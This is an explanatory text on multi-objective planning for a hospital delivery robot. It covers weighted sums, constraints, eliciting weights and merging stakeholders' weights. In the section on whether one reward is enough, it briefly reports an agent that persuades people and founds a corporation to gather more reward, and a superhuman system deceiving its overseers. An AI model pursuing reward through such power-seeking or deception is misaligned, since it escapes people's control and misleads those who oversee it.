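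The ranking reversed in Four-Room, a larger game with three kinds of object to collect and a Pareto front of unknown shape. Over 64 weight settings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38 and Chebyshev 49. The weighted sum also found more solutions, 12 to 9 in the paper's table and 14 to 11 in its text. Pareto Q-learning failed because the game had too many situations. In both games, the weighted methods lost solutions they had found earlier in training. The agents applied the rule action by action, and Shah and Jeewa acknowledge that Chebyshev used this way is not guaranteed to produce a Pareto-optimal policy. Two games can't settle which rule is better in general, but they do show that a rule that can reach a compromise in theory may fail to find it in training.

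### Limits, thresholds and strict priorities

Many people don't think of safety as something to trade at all. They want a minimum. A hard constraint expresses this directly:

maximise speed, subject to safety ≥ limit

The software guide *Optimization Toolbox* presents setting a limit as a way around some of the weighted sum's problems with dented fronts. A limit of 0.3 excludes X, and the robot takes Z because it is faster than Y. Roijers and colleagues stress that a limit is very different from a large weight, because any plan that breaks the limit, however good otherwise, ranks below every plan that meets it.

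A constraint on safety also produces a sudden jump in behaviour, but at a different point. If the minimum safety score is 0.4, the robot still takes Z. If it is 0.41, the robot takes Y, and its speed score drops from 0.4 to zero. Safety above the minimum doesn't affect the choice. If the minimum is 0.3 and a new route opens with a speed score of 0.41 and a safety score of 0.3, the planner will choose it over Z, losing a quarter of Z's safety score to gain 0.01 in speed. If no route meets the minimum, the planner can't choose one.

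For that last reason, designers often keep hard limits for a few things. In *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016) separate mandatory requirements from "nice-to-have" ones. In their example of a system for arranging meetings, scheduling the meeting is mandatory, while low cost and fast scheduling, defined as strictly less than five hours, are nice to have. Making the schedule by hand takes three hours and telephoning the participants takes two, so doing both takes exactly five hours and fails to meet the target.

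A ranked threshold is less strict than a constraint. The designers rank safety above speed but give credit for safety only up to a threshold. The planner compares routes by the smaller of their safety score and the threshold, and breaks ties by speed. With a threshold of 0.3, Y and Z both get full credit, and Z wins because it is faster. If Y is closed for repairs and the threshold is 0.5, no route passes. A constraint would then leave the robot parked, while the ranked threshold sends it along Z, which comes closest to passing. Below the threshold, however, even a tiny difference in safety outweighs any difference in speed. A route at (1, 0.39) would lose to Z, although it is more than twice as fast and almost as safe.

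A strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic, removes the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues define it as optimising one objective and then using the next only to choose among the plans that tie for best. The robot takes Y if safety comes first and X if speed comes first, but never Z. With safety first, it would also refuse a route at (1, 0.99), because Y is a hundredth of a point safer.

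Exact ties are common when an objective is a count, such as the number of unmet requests, but rare when it is a measurement. If the top objective is a measurement, the objectives ranked below it may therefore never affect the robot's behaviour. If the safety scores are estimates, small errors in them will also determine which route the robot chooses. Treating differences below some tolerance as ties helps with both problems, provided the stakeholder agrees to the tolerance.

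Designers sometimes imitate a strict order of priorities by giving one objective nearly all the weight in a sum. With a safety weight of 0.99, a full point of speed still outweighs any lead in safety smaller than about 0.0101, so the robot would still take the route at (1, 0.99). For a fixed list of plans, some weight is always high enough to reproduce the strict order, but a robot that meets new maps every day has no fixed list, and a weight that worked on earlier maps may fail on a new one.

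### The average trip or every trip

Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each delivery and takes X on heads and Y on tails. Over many trips its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), better than Z on both attributes, but every trip is one of the extremes the manager wanted to avoid.

Whether the coin toss is better than Z depends on when the planner applies the utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing it:

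utility of the average outcome = u(average of the outcomes)

average utility of the outcomes = average of u(each outcome)

Under the Chebyshev penalty with equal weights, the choice between the coin toss and Z depends on when the planner averages the outcomes. If it averages them before applying the rule, the coin toss falls short by 0.5 on each attribute, so its penalty is 0.25, which beats Z's 0.3. If it applies the rule to each trip first, every toss has a penalty of 0.5 and Z wins. With a weighted sum, the toss scores 0.5 in either order. A team that replaces a weighted sum with another rule must therefore decide which step comes first. Rădulescu and colleagues report that most research on planning and learning with several objectives applies the utility function to averaged outcomes.

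Constraints have the same ambiguity, with more alarming results. Suppose the manager demands a safety score of at least 0.3, and the software applies this to the average. Taking X on seven trips in ten and Y on the other three gives an average safety of 0.3 and an average speed of 0.7, well above Z's 0.4. This meets the limit exactly, but the robot takes the most dangerous route on most of its trips. Such mixing is not unique to this example, since Roijers and colleagues describe planning methods for constrained problems whose solutions include random choices.

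They also prove that if random mixing is acceptable and only averages count, designers can ignore plans like Z, because some mixture of plans on the convex hull always does at least as well. A robot could get nearly the same averages by alternating between X and Y. But Roijers and colleagues warn that deciding a patient's treatment by tossing a coin may be unethical.

Rădulescu and colleagues use two commuters to show when each reading fits. One wants to stay within a monthly travel budget and be on time at least three days in four, so averages over the month matter. The other cannot be late on any day, so each day matters separately. The hospital robot's electricity use can be averaged like the first commuter's spending. Its collisions should be judged trip by trip, because later careful trips don't help a patient it has already hit.

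### Is one number enough?

The choice of rule reflects an older argument about whether a single reward can express every goal a system should have. Roijers and colleagues quote the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. They point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In Go, it learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without being given weights for any of them. They discuss multiple objectives only briefly, writing that a single reward can represent weighted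 combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that they prefer a general method to special ones for problems with many objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums cannot reach some compromises and that no single number can, in general, represent a strict priority order. They also object on practical grounds that a system trained only on the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. A system that tracks each objective separately can switch almost at once and can report which trade-off lay behind a decision. They add that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, even though evolution selects for reproduction alone. They find it worrying that Silver and colleagues illustrate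 their idea with an agent that collects pebbles and goes on to persuade people, build technologies and found a corporation to get more of them.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing some reward, and they warn against confusing it with the claim that rewards can express every goal. An unreachable compromise counts against the claim about goals, but it gives little reason to think that an agent with one reward would be unintelligent.

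Route Z is weaker evidence than it looks, even against the claim about goals, because a single reward need not be a weighted sum. A designer could reward the robot once, at the end of each trip, with the lower of its two scores. Z would earn 0.4 and the other routes nothing, so a robot with this single reward would choose Z, the compromise. The robot would have to track its totals throughout the trip, however, and Roijers and colleagues caution that adding history to the description of each state can make planning intractable.

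No payment per trip can represent the preferences of a stakeholder who cares about averages and strictly prefers the coin toss to both X and Y. The expected payment for the toss is halfway between the payments for the two routes, so it can't exceed both. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly when a single reward without memory can express a task with several objectives, and find that it usually cannot. Vamplew and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument for someone designing a planner, because keeping the scores separate until the final choice leaves every rule for combining them available and lets people see what the system gave up. They don't claim that this guarantees safety, and they accept that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers however many objectives it has.

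### Matching the rule to the priority

Stakeholders rarely ask for a rule by name, but the way they talk about a priority usually points to one.

| What the stakeholder might say | Rule that fits | What to ask before using it |
|---|---|---|
| "A minute saved is always worth the same extra cost." | Weighted sum | Is there a compromise you would prefer to both extremes? |
| "I want a balance, with nothing left far behind." | Chebyshev distance, or a smooth version with little smoothing | What would the ideal be on each attribute? |
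| "It must never fall below this level." | Hard constraint | On every trip or on average? What should happen if no plan passes? |
| "Get it up to this level, then go as fast as you can." | Threshold with a ranking | Just below the level, is a tiny gain worth any loss of speed? |
| "Nothing else counts until this is as good as possible." | Strict priority order | How small a difference should count as a tie? |

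Most systems need a mixture of methods for combining objectives. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hard constraints to define which policies are safe, then applies a smooth Chebyshev rule to those policies. It proves that varying the weights recovers every outcome on the Pareto front of the safe policies. The hospital could similarly set a collision limit for every trip, then balance travel time against privacy among the routes that meet it.

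Designers who are unsure can describe X, Y and Z to the stakeholder before asking for any weights. A stakeholder who picks Z has ruled out a weighted sum on those scales. If the stakeholder also prefers Z to the coin toss, the planner should evaluate each trip separately.

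## Getting weights from one person

A hospital manager's statement that safety matters more than privacy is of no use to a robot's designers until they know how much safety is at stake. The manager might accept a scuffed wall to keep the robot out of a patient's room, but refuse to risk a patient's broken hip for any amount of privacy. Even Monat, who defends plain questions about importance, accepts that such statements depend on a range. Someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money has a range in mind, even if nobody asks what it is. If a critic then sets trillions of dollars against the life of a mass murderer, the speaker will probably reply that they didn't mean people or sums like that.

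Suppose the designers have fixed the ranges at 3 (best) to 6 (worst) for time, 0 to 2 for collision cost and 0 to 3 for intrusiveness. On these scales, route A, which passes through two occupied locations, leads by 0.195 on time and 0.5 on collisions. Route B, which disturbs nobody, leads by 1 on intrusiveness. The designers still have to find out the manager's weights.

### Ratings, swings and trade-offs

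The quickest method is direct rating. An analyst asks the manager to divide 100 points among the attributes according to their importance, without mentioning the attributes' ranges. The manager gives 50 to collisions, 30 to time and 20 to intrusiveness. With these weights, route A scores 0.309 and the other route 0.2, so the robot takes route A.

In swing weighting, the analyst describes an imaginary route that is as bad as possible on every attribute: 6 units of time, a collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness of 3. The manager picks collisions as the attribute they would most like to move from worst to best, and that improvement gets 100 points. They then rate the other two improvements against it, giving 60 to intrusiveness and 40 to time. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for collisions, 0.3 for intrusiveness and 0.2 for time, and the robot takes route B by 0.3 to 0.289.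 These weights can be consistent with the manager's earlier ratings, because time may matter more than privacy in general even if three units of driving matter less than entering two occupied locations.

The trade-off procedure replaces ratings with pairs of imaginary routes. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out the steps. The first route in a pair has no intrusiveness but the worst time and collision cost. The second has the worst time and intrusiveness, and the manager lowers its collision cost from 2 until the two routes seem equally good. Suppose that happens at 0.8, where the collision score is 0.6. Everything else cancels, which leaves:

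intrusiveness weight = collision weight × 0.6

A similar pair for time might balance at a collision cost of 1.2, which makes the time weight 0.4 times the collision weight. Since the weights sum to 1, they are again 0.5 for collisions, 0.3 for intrusiveness and 0.2 for time.

A pricing question puts the trade-off into a unit that people already use, often money. For the robot, the unit could be driving time, and the analyst could ask how much longer a trip may take to keep the robot out of both occupied locations. The weights just obtained imply an answer of 4.5 units. If the manager says 1.5 instead, the analyst should show the manager both figures and ask again.

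### Pairwise comparison and its consistency check

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed, the manager compares the attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the manager rates collisions 2 against intrusiveness and 3 against time, and intrusiveness 3 against time. The analyst multiplies each attribute's three ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself, and takes the cube root:

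- collisions: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82
- intrusiveness: ∛(½ × 1 × 3) = 1.14
- time: ∛(⅓ × ⅓ × 1) = 0.48

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14. With more than three attributes, Saaty's standard calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three attributes, the eigenvector gives these same weights.

The manager's answers don't quite agree. If collisions count twice as much as intrusiveness and three times as much as time, intrusiveness should count 1.5 times as much as time, but the manager said 3. The consistency check measures such gaps. With three attributes, let r be the stated ratio divided by the implied one, here 3/1.5 = 2. Then:

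λ = 1 + ∛r + 1/∛r = 3.054

consistency index = (λ − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.027

consistency ratio = 0.027 / 0.58 = 0.046

The 0.58 is the average index for tables of this size filled in at random. By convention, analysts accept a ratio of up to 0.1, so these answers pass. If the manager had said that time was three times as important as intrusiveness, the ratio would have been 0.22 and the analyst would have asked for a revision.

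The check catches contradictions, but a manager who ignores the ranges can still get a perfect score. Sun and colleagues add that weights from this process mean something different from weights based on trade-offs. A trade-off weight measures how much of one attribute makes up for a loss on another, which is what a planner's weighted sum requires.

### Weights that barely move with the range

If a range doubles, its weight has to rise, or each unit of the attribute will count for less. Researchers measure how far people follow this rule with the range sensitivity index:

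index = (actual change in odds) / (required change in odds), where odds = weight / (1 − weight)

The index is 1 if someone adjusts fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat's literature review, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs.

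Suppose a new ward opens and the designers extend the intrusiveness scale from 3 to 6. The manager's priorities are unchanged, and the swing weights above were right for the old scale. The next table shows what happens if the manager adjusts as Fischer's participants did and keeps the other two weights in proportion.

| Method | Index | New weight on intrusiveness | Worth of each unit of intrusiveness, relative to before | Route |
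|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.32 | 56% | A |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.41 | 81% | A |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.41 to 0.43 | 82% to 89% | A |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.46 | 100% | B |

Lengthening a scale would make the robot start driving through the occupied locations with every method that Fischer tested. The two routes were nearly tied, so a small error in the weights is enough to change the robot's choice. If one route had been clearly better, the robot would usually have chosen it even with weights from direct rating.

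The finding has held up fairly well. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods tested, though a regression procedure did better than direct ratios. Their index averaged 0.34, and Gedenk and Sattler found the same average twelve years later. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The exception used artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they had only the range to go on. The main contrary result comes from Goldstein, who asked graduate students about apartments and found relatively high sensitivity.

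Monat suggests that people adjust so little because they regard importance as part of their values. Lowering the weight on safety because all the options are about equally safe feels like admitting that safety doesn't matter. In his experiment with car buyers, among people whose swing weights gave the ranking he considered wrong, the median weight on price was 0.36 when prices varied by $10,000 and 0.33 when they varied by $200. Among the rest, it fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

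Monat combines his fixed ranges with plain questions about importance, which 67% of his participants preferred to swing questions. Designers can also use swing questions with fixed ranges. Monat doubts this because the analyst would then seem to allow for the range twice, but that objection looks mistaken, since a score measures where a route lies within the range and a swing weight measures how much the whole range is worth.

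### Attributes that gain weight in detail

Splitting collisions into three kinds of harm helps to avoid double counting, but it can also change the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt gave people three objectives and described them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options.

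One explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model of this to estimate the distortion and correct for it. Suppose the manager's true weights are 0.5 for collisions, 0.3 for intrusiveness and 0.2 for time, but the manager moves only halfway from equal weights to these. With three attributes, the weight on collisions starts at a third and ends at 0.417, and the robot takes route B. If collisions are split into three kinds of harm, there are five attributes, each starting at a fifth. The combined weight on collisions then starts at three-fifths and ends at 0.55, while intrusiveness ends at 0.25. If the three kinds of harm rise and fall together, the robot now takes route A. A safety team that lists hazards in more detail may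 therefore send the robot through a patient's room.

It is less certain how common this is among individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier experimenters averaged weights over large groups. Averages drift towards equal weights and may not describe anyone in the group. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports a later experiment in which splitting an attribute sometimes lowered its weight and sometimes raised it. The paper's explanation is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel. A manager who assigns 100, 90, 80 and so on down a list will give an objective more total weight if it appears as three items near the top. On either account, the practical advice is to get weights from both the short list and the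 long list and ask about any difference.

People also tend to weight attributes too equally when no attribute is split. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan had students weight the attributes of modes of transport by swing weighting, which starts from the most important attribute, and by SMART, a rating method that starts from the least important. With both methods, they gave too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones. The trade-off procedure seems to err in the other direction, since Fischer's participants gave their top attribute more weight in trade-offs than in either of the other methods.

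### Where a trade-off question starts

Sun and colleagues suspected that the trade-off procedure goes wrong because people start from an attribute's worst level and stop improving it too soon. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the robot's case, the manager lowers the collision cost from 2 and should stop at 0.8. If the manager stops at 0.9, the intrusiveness weight falls from 0.3 to 0.282 and the robot switches to route A.

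The researchers tested the idea with 336 people in six European countries, who weighed an apartment's rent, commute and distance to the shops. They calculated each person's weights twice, once with the most important attribute as the one to adjust and once with the least important as the reference. If people answered consistently, the two results would agree.

| Attribute, by each person's own ranking | Most important as reference | Least important as reference |
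|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the predicted directions. Some individual differences were much larger than the averages, and one person's middle weight differed by 0.655 between the two calculations. The questions were evidently hard. Of the 404 people who finished, 68 gave answers outside the allowed ranges or the same answer throughout one part, so the researchers excluded them.

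Their remedy, the best-worst trade-off, uses both references and finds the weights that fit all the answers as closely as possible. It significantly raised the middle weight compared with the usual procedure, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it reduces anchoring. But nobody knows the participants' true weights, and a method that combines two sets of answers will tend to give weights between them whether or not the true weights lie there. The stronger reason to use it is that the analyst can tell from a large gap between the two sets that a person's answers are unreliable.

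Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found that status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever one already has, affected the weights people gave. Working through scores and weights still made the bias in their final choices significantly smaller. Sun also studied how people locate the middle of a single attribute's scale, where the analyst's suggested starting value distorts the answer. Leaving out the starting value, or adding one from the opposite end, reduced the distortion.

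### From choices to a region of weights

An analyst can avoid numbers altogether by asking the manager to choose between whole plans. If the manager prefers route B to route A, then any acceptable weights must satisfy:

intrusiveness weight > 0.195 × time weight + 0.5 × collision weight

Each choice rules out some weights in this way and leaves a smaller region. Shi and Knox make this the last step of their framework for designing reward functions, after people have turned their objectives into measurable quantities and removed the overlaps. Their software starts with all non-negative weights and finds the centre of the region. It then invents two plans that tie at that centre, so that either answer cuts off a large part of the region. For the robot, the first pair might be a collision-free route through both occupied locations and a route that avoids them at the maximum collision cost, with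 equal times. The number of questions grows in proportion to:

n × log(n × R / ε)

where n is the number of attributes, R the size of the starting region and ε the error that the designers will tolerate. The result is a set of weights, all of which agree with everything the person has said. If every set of weights in the region sends the robot along the same route, the designers can stop asking, at least for that map.

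Shi and Knox guarantee that the answers will never conflict, because each new question splits what is left of the region. They don't discuss the drawback, which is that if the manager misreads one question, the true weights may fall outside the region and no later answer will reveal the mistake.

The same problem arises when no weights fit a person's preferences, as with a manager who prefers the compromise route Z, at (0.4, 0.4), to both the fast route X and the safe route Y. Choosing Z over X implies a speed weight below 0.4. Every such weight ranks Y above Z, so the software doesn't ask the manager to compare them, and the designers never find out that a weighted sum can't represent this manager's preferences. Shi and Knox present mathematics but no trial with people, so nobody yet knows how often either failure would occur. Repeating an early question and adding a few that earlier answers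 already settle would expose both.

Other methods treat choices as noisy. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, makes a choice more likely as the difference in utility grows:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(utility of B − utility of A))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% probability, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. One unusual answer then shifts the estimated weights without permanently ruling out any others.

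Both approaches still require the manager to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that "I can't rank these" is a meaningful answer when one plan is faster and the other safer. Such answers are commonly discarded, but their model keeps them and learns a separate score for each objective. This makes fitting harder. They prove that no model with the properties they want can guarantee a fitting problem with a single valley, so software may settle on a solution that isn't the best. Someone must also still supply weights to combine the scores, because a robot at a junction has to take one route or the other.

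### Treating stated weights as evidence

Often a designer has already written down some weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat them as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that designers tend to pick weights that produce good behaviour there:

probability of stating these weights ∝ e^(β × true utility of the behaviour they produce in those situations)

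The number β represents how reliably the designer chooses good weights. The robot uses it to infer the range of true weights that could explain the stated ones.

Suppose an engineer sets the robot's weights for a warehouse without private rooms and leaves the intrusiveness weight at 0. Any other value would have produced the same routes, so the 0 is not evidence of how much privacy matters. If the robot moves to a hospital, it should remain unsure how much intrusion matters. A planner that is cautious when unsure takes route B or asks. The paper's example is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt paths but forgot about lava.

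The method assumes that the designer chose good weights for the familiar situations. Shi and Knox observe that even experts usually arrive at reward functions by trial and error, and the results still often conflict with what people prefer. If the warehouse weights were already poor, the robot will draw confident but wrong conclusions from them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it compares the stated weights with others the designer could have chosen, and each alternative needs its own plan. A robot that is cautious about everything unfamiliar would also avoid a harmless new corridor as well as a ward.

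### What the answers cost

The number of answers is a rough guide to the effort each method takes.

| Method | Numerical answers for 3 attributes | For 10 attributes | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 3 | 10 | Weights hardly reflect the ranges |
| Swing weighting | 2, after a ranking | 9 | Partial adjustment to ranges; weights too equal |
| Trade-offs | 2, after a ranking | 9 | Anchoring; too much weight on the top attribute |
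| Best-worst trade-off | 3, after a ranking | 17 | Any error that both references share |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | 3 | 45 | Consistent answers that ignore the ranges |

Choices between plans need no numbers from the manager, but the count depends on how precise the weights must be.

Most of the available timings are for related methods from market research. Lenz and Schoop (2019), in *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment*, collected averages from earlier studies, ranging from 6.5 to 21.6 minutes. The fastest method was a shortened form of the Analytic Hierarchy Process that compares each attribute with only four others, so ten attributes need 20 comparisons instead of 45. The slowest probably took so long because its software was slow. Participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues took just under 17 minutes on average, but that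 covered two decision problems and questions about the scales.

With three attributes, getting the weights takes little of the manager's time. Swing weighting on fixed ranges requires a ranking and two ratings. Two trade-off questions, one about privacy and one about collisions, add perhaps a minute and would have revealed the gap between 4.5 units of driving and 1.5.

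## Merging the weights of several stakeholders

A hospital robot usually has to satisfy more than one person. The operations manager, who runs the deliveries, gives time a weight of 0.8 and gives collisions and intrusiveness 0.1 each. The safety officer gives collisions 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The planner can use only one set of weights, so the designers have to merge these two.

Two routes are open. Route N scores 0.6 on time, 0.6 on collisions and 0.2 on intrusiveness. Route M scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so it is a little slower and riskier but disturbs hardly anyone. For the manager, N is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 and M is worth 0.54. The safety officer's totals are the same, because each route's time score equals its collision score, so both people prefer N.

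The obvious way to merge the weights is to take the arithmetic mean of the two weights on each attribute. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.283 for time, 0.283 for collisions and 0.1 for intrusiveness. Dividing each by their total, 0.666, makes these weights sum to 1.

| Method | Merged weights (time, collisions, intrusiveness) | Route N | Route M | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
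| Arithmetic mean | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.54 | N |
| Geometric mean | 0.425, 0.425, 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.56 | M |

With the geometric mean, the robot takes the route that both people consider worse, even though neither asked for more privacy. They disagree about time and collisions, so the geometric mean gives those two priorities less weight than the arithmetic mean would. They agree about intrusiveness, so its weight stays at 0.1 until the final division raises it to 0.15, which is above the 0.125 at which the planner switches to M. Sharper disagreement makes the effect larger. If each person had given 0.89 to their own priority and 0.01 to the other's, the merged weight on intrusiveness would have been 0.35.

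### Why the arithmetic mean keeps unanimous choices

When both people use the same scores, the arithmetic mean cannot overrule them like this:

total under the averaged weights = average of the two people's totals

If N has the higher total for each person, it also has the higher average. The same holds for any number of people, and for weighted averages in which some people count more than others.

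The economist John Harsanyi proved a broader result in 1955. He assumed that each person and the group rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that the group adopts any preference all its members share. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the members apply different weights to the same scores, the merged weights must therefore be some average of the individual ones. Every average of the manager's and the safety officer's weights leaves intrusiveness at 0.1, so no division of influence between them could justify 0.15. The theorem doesn't determine how much influence each person should have.

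The guarantee can fail if people score the plans differently. Suppose a manager weights time at 0.9 and privacy at 0.1, while a nurse weights each at 0.5. The manager scores a fast route 0.1 higher than a quiet one on time and 0.8 lower on privacy. The nurse scores it 0.2 higher on time and 0.1 lower on privacy. Both prefer the fast route, because its weighted lead on time exceeds its weighted deficit on privacy (0.09 against 0.08 for the manager, 0.10 against 0.05 for the nurse). If the designers average the weights and the scores separately, the lead becomes 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 and the deficit 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the robot takes the quiet route. Averaging each person's total score for each route would preserve their shared preference.

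### The fault in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Geometric averaging became common because it suits pairwise comparisons. The manager considers time 8 times as important as collisions, and the safety officer considers it one-eighth as important. The arithmetic mean of 8 and ⅛ is 4.06. Averaging the reversed comparisons also gives 4.06, so each attribute would be about four times as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. But if the designers merge all the comparisons this way and then calculate weights with the cube-root method, they get exactly the weights that select M.

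Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, showed by counterexample that the geometric mean, then the most widely used method, can violate Pareto optimality. Here, Pareto optimality means that a group should not reject an option that all its members prefer. The weighted arithmetic mean satisfied every condition they tested except independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that other options not affect how two options compare. Yedla and Shrestha (2007), in *Application of Analytic Hierarchy Process to Prioritize Urban Transport Options*, tested several merging methods on transport choices for Delhi, and the geometric mean did poorly there too.

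The fault can occur even when everyone agrees on the weights. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe three people who compare two options on three equally weighted criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer the second option by 2 to 1, while the third prefers the first option by 99 to 1. The geometric mean of their judgments is 2.91 to 1 for the first option. The second criterion has the same pattern, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, everyone prefers the second option by 9 to 1. Each person's own total is higher for the second option, but the total from the merged judgments is higher for the first, by about 0.53 to 0.47.

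Forman and Peniwati don't see this as a reason to abandon the method. They argue that if members give up their own preferences for the good of the organisation, the group becomes a new individual, and what each member would have chosen no longer matters. If members keep their own values, the group should average their final totals for each option, and either kind of mean then preserves any unanimous preference. Van den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, also question whether Pareto optimality is a legitimate requirement, and propose a geometric procedure that meets all the conditions.

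Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, go further and recommend against the arithmetic mean altogether. They reason that only the ratios between weights are meaningful, so a group should average the ratios, which leads to the geometric mean. That makes sense for summarising what a group thinks about importance, but a planner multiplies the weights by scores and adds the results, and the example of N and M shows that the geometric mean can then go wrong. They also cite Forman and Peniwati's result that the geometric mean preserves Pareto optimality, but that result applies to totals for options, not to attribute weights. For a hospital whose staff keep their own views, the arithmetic mean is the better default, although the counterexamples don't show that the geometric mean often goes wrong.

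A separate fault affects teams that compare whole plans in pairs. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) explains that Saaty's eigenvector method can give a group a different first choice from the one its members share, while the simpler method of taking the geometric mean of each row cannot. The fault can occur only with four or more items, as *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited* (2017) points out, but it can occur even when the comparisons pass the usual consistency check. The geometric-mean method protects only the order of the items in the table. For N and M, those items are attributes and the routes are scored later, so the method does not protect the order of the routes.

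Averaging the weights of more people reduces random errors but not the errors they share. If everyone adjusts too little for the range of a scale, so will the group. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2014), in *Empirical properties of group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, found in experimental data that cognitive distortions disturbed group results more than random errors did.

### How a stakeholder gains by exaggerating

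On the original small map with fixed ranges, route A leads by 0.195 on time and 0.5 on collisions, and route B leads by 1 on intrusiveness. The operations manager prefers A. A ward nurse who gives time a weight of 0.2, collisions 0.2 and intrusiveness 0.6 prefers B. If both report their weights honestly, the averages are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35, and the robot takes B because its weighted advantage is 0.35, compared with 0.17 for A.

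If the manager claims to care only about time, B still wins, by 0.3 to 0.167. If the manager claims to care only about collisions, the average weights become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and A wins by 0.32 to 0.3. The manager's true weight for collisions is only 0.1, but overstating it secures the preferred route because A's lead over B is greater on collisions than on time.

The nurse can respond by putting all the weight on intrusiveness, which makes the average weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and brings back route B. Both people care about time, but the robot now ignores it on this and every later trip. The manager has some reason to be honest, because false weights could slow deliveries elsewhere. That reason would disappear if the weights applied to only one trip.

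Exaggerating also increases a person's influence under geometric averaging. In Forman and Peniwati's example, the third person answered 99 to 1, but anything above 4 to 1 would have outvoted the other two on the first criterion, and Saaty's ordinary scale goes up to 9. If people enter weights directly, a single zero removes an attribute for the whole group, however much the others care about it.

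Mohammadi and colleagues propose a version of the geometric mean that automatically gives less influence to people whose weights are far from the majority's. This would limit the effect of exaggerated answers, but it would also discount the views of the only nurse on a committee of managers. They also suggest using unusual answers as a starting point for discussion, which is safer because someone can ask the nurse for reasons.

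### Negotiating with software

*Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) acknowledges the problem of exaggeration, and its method relies on discussion as well as averaging. The method adapts the Delphi technique, in which people give their views, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2022) describes a web application that implements the method.

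Each stakeholder uses sliders to compare the attributes in pairs, and can add limits such as a maximum speed, with a reason for each. The software checks each person's answers for contradictions and then measures how far the group agrees, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12S / (k² × (n³ − n))

Here k is the number of people and n the number of attributes. To find S, the software adds up each attribute's ranks, squares each sum's distance from the average sum, and adds the squares. W runs from 0 to 1, and the software prompts people to negotiate if W is below 0.3. It suggests changes by a single person that would raise W enough, such as moving a particular slider, and people discuss these in a chat window. The final weights are an arithmetic average, in which some people may count more than others.

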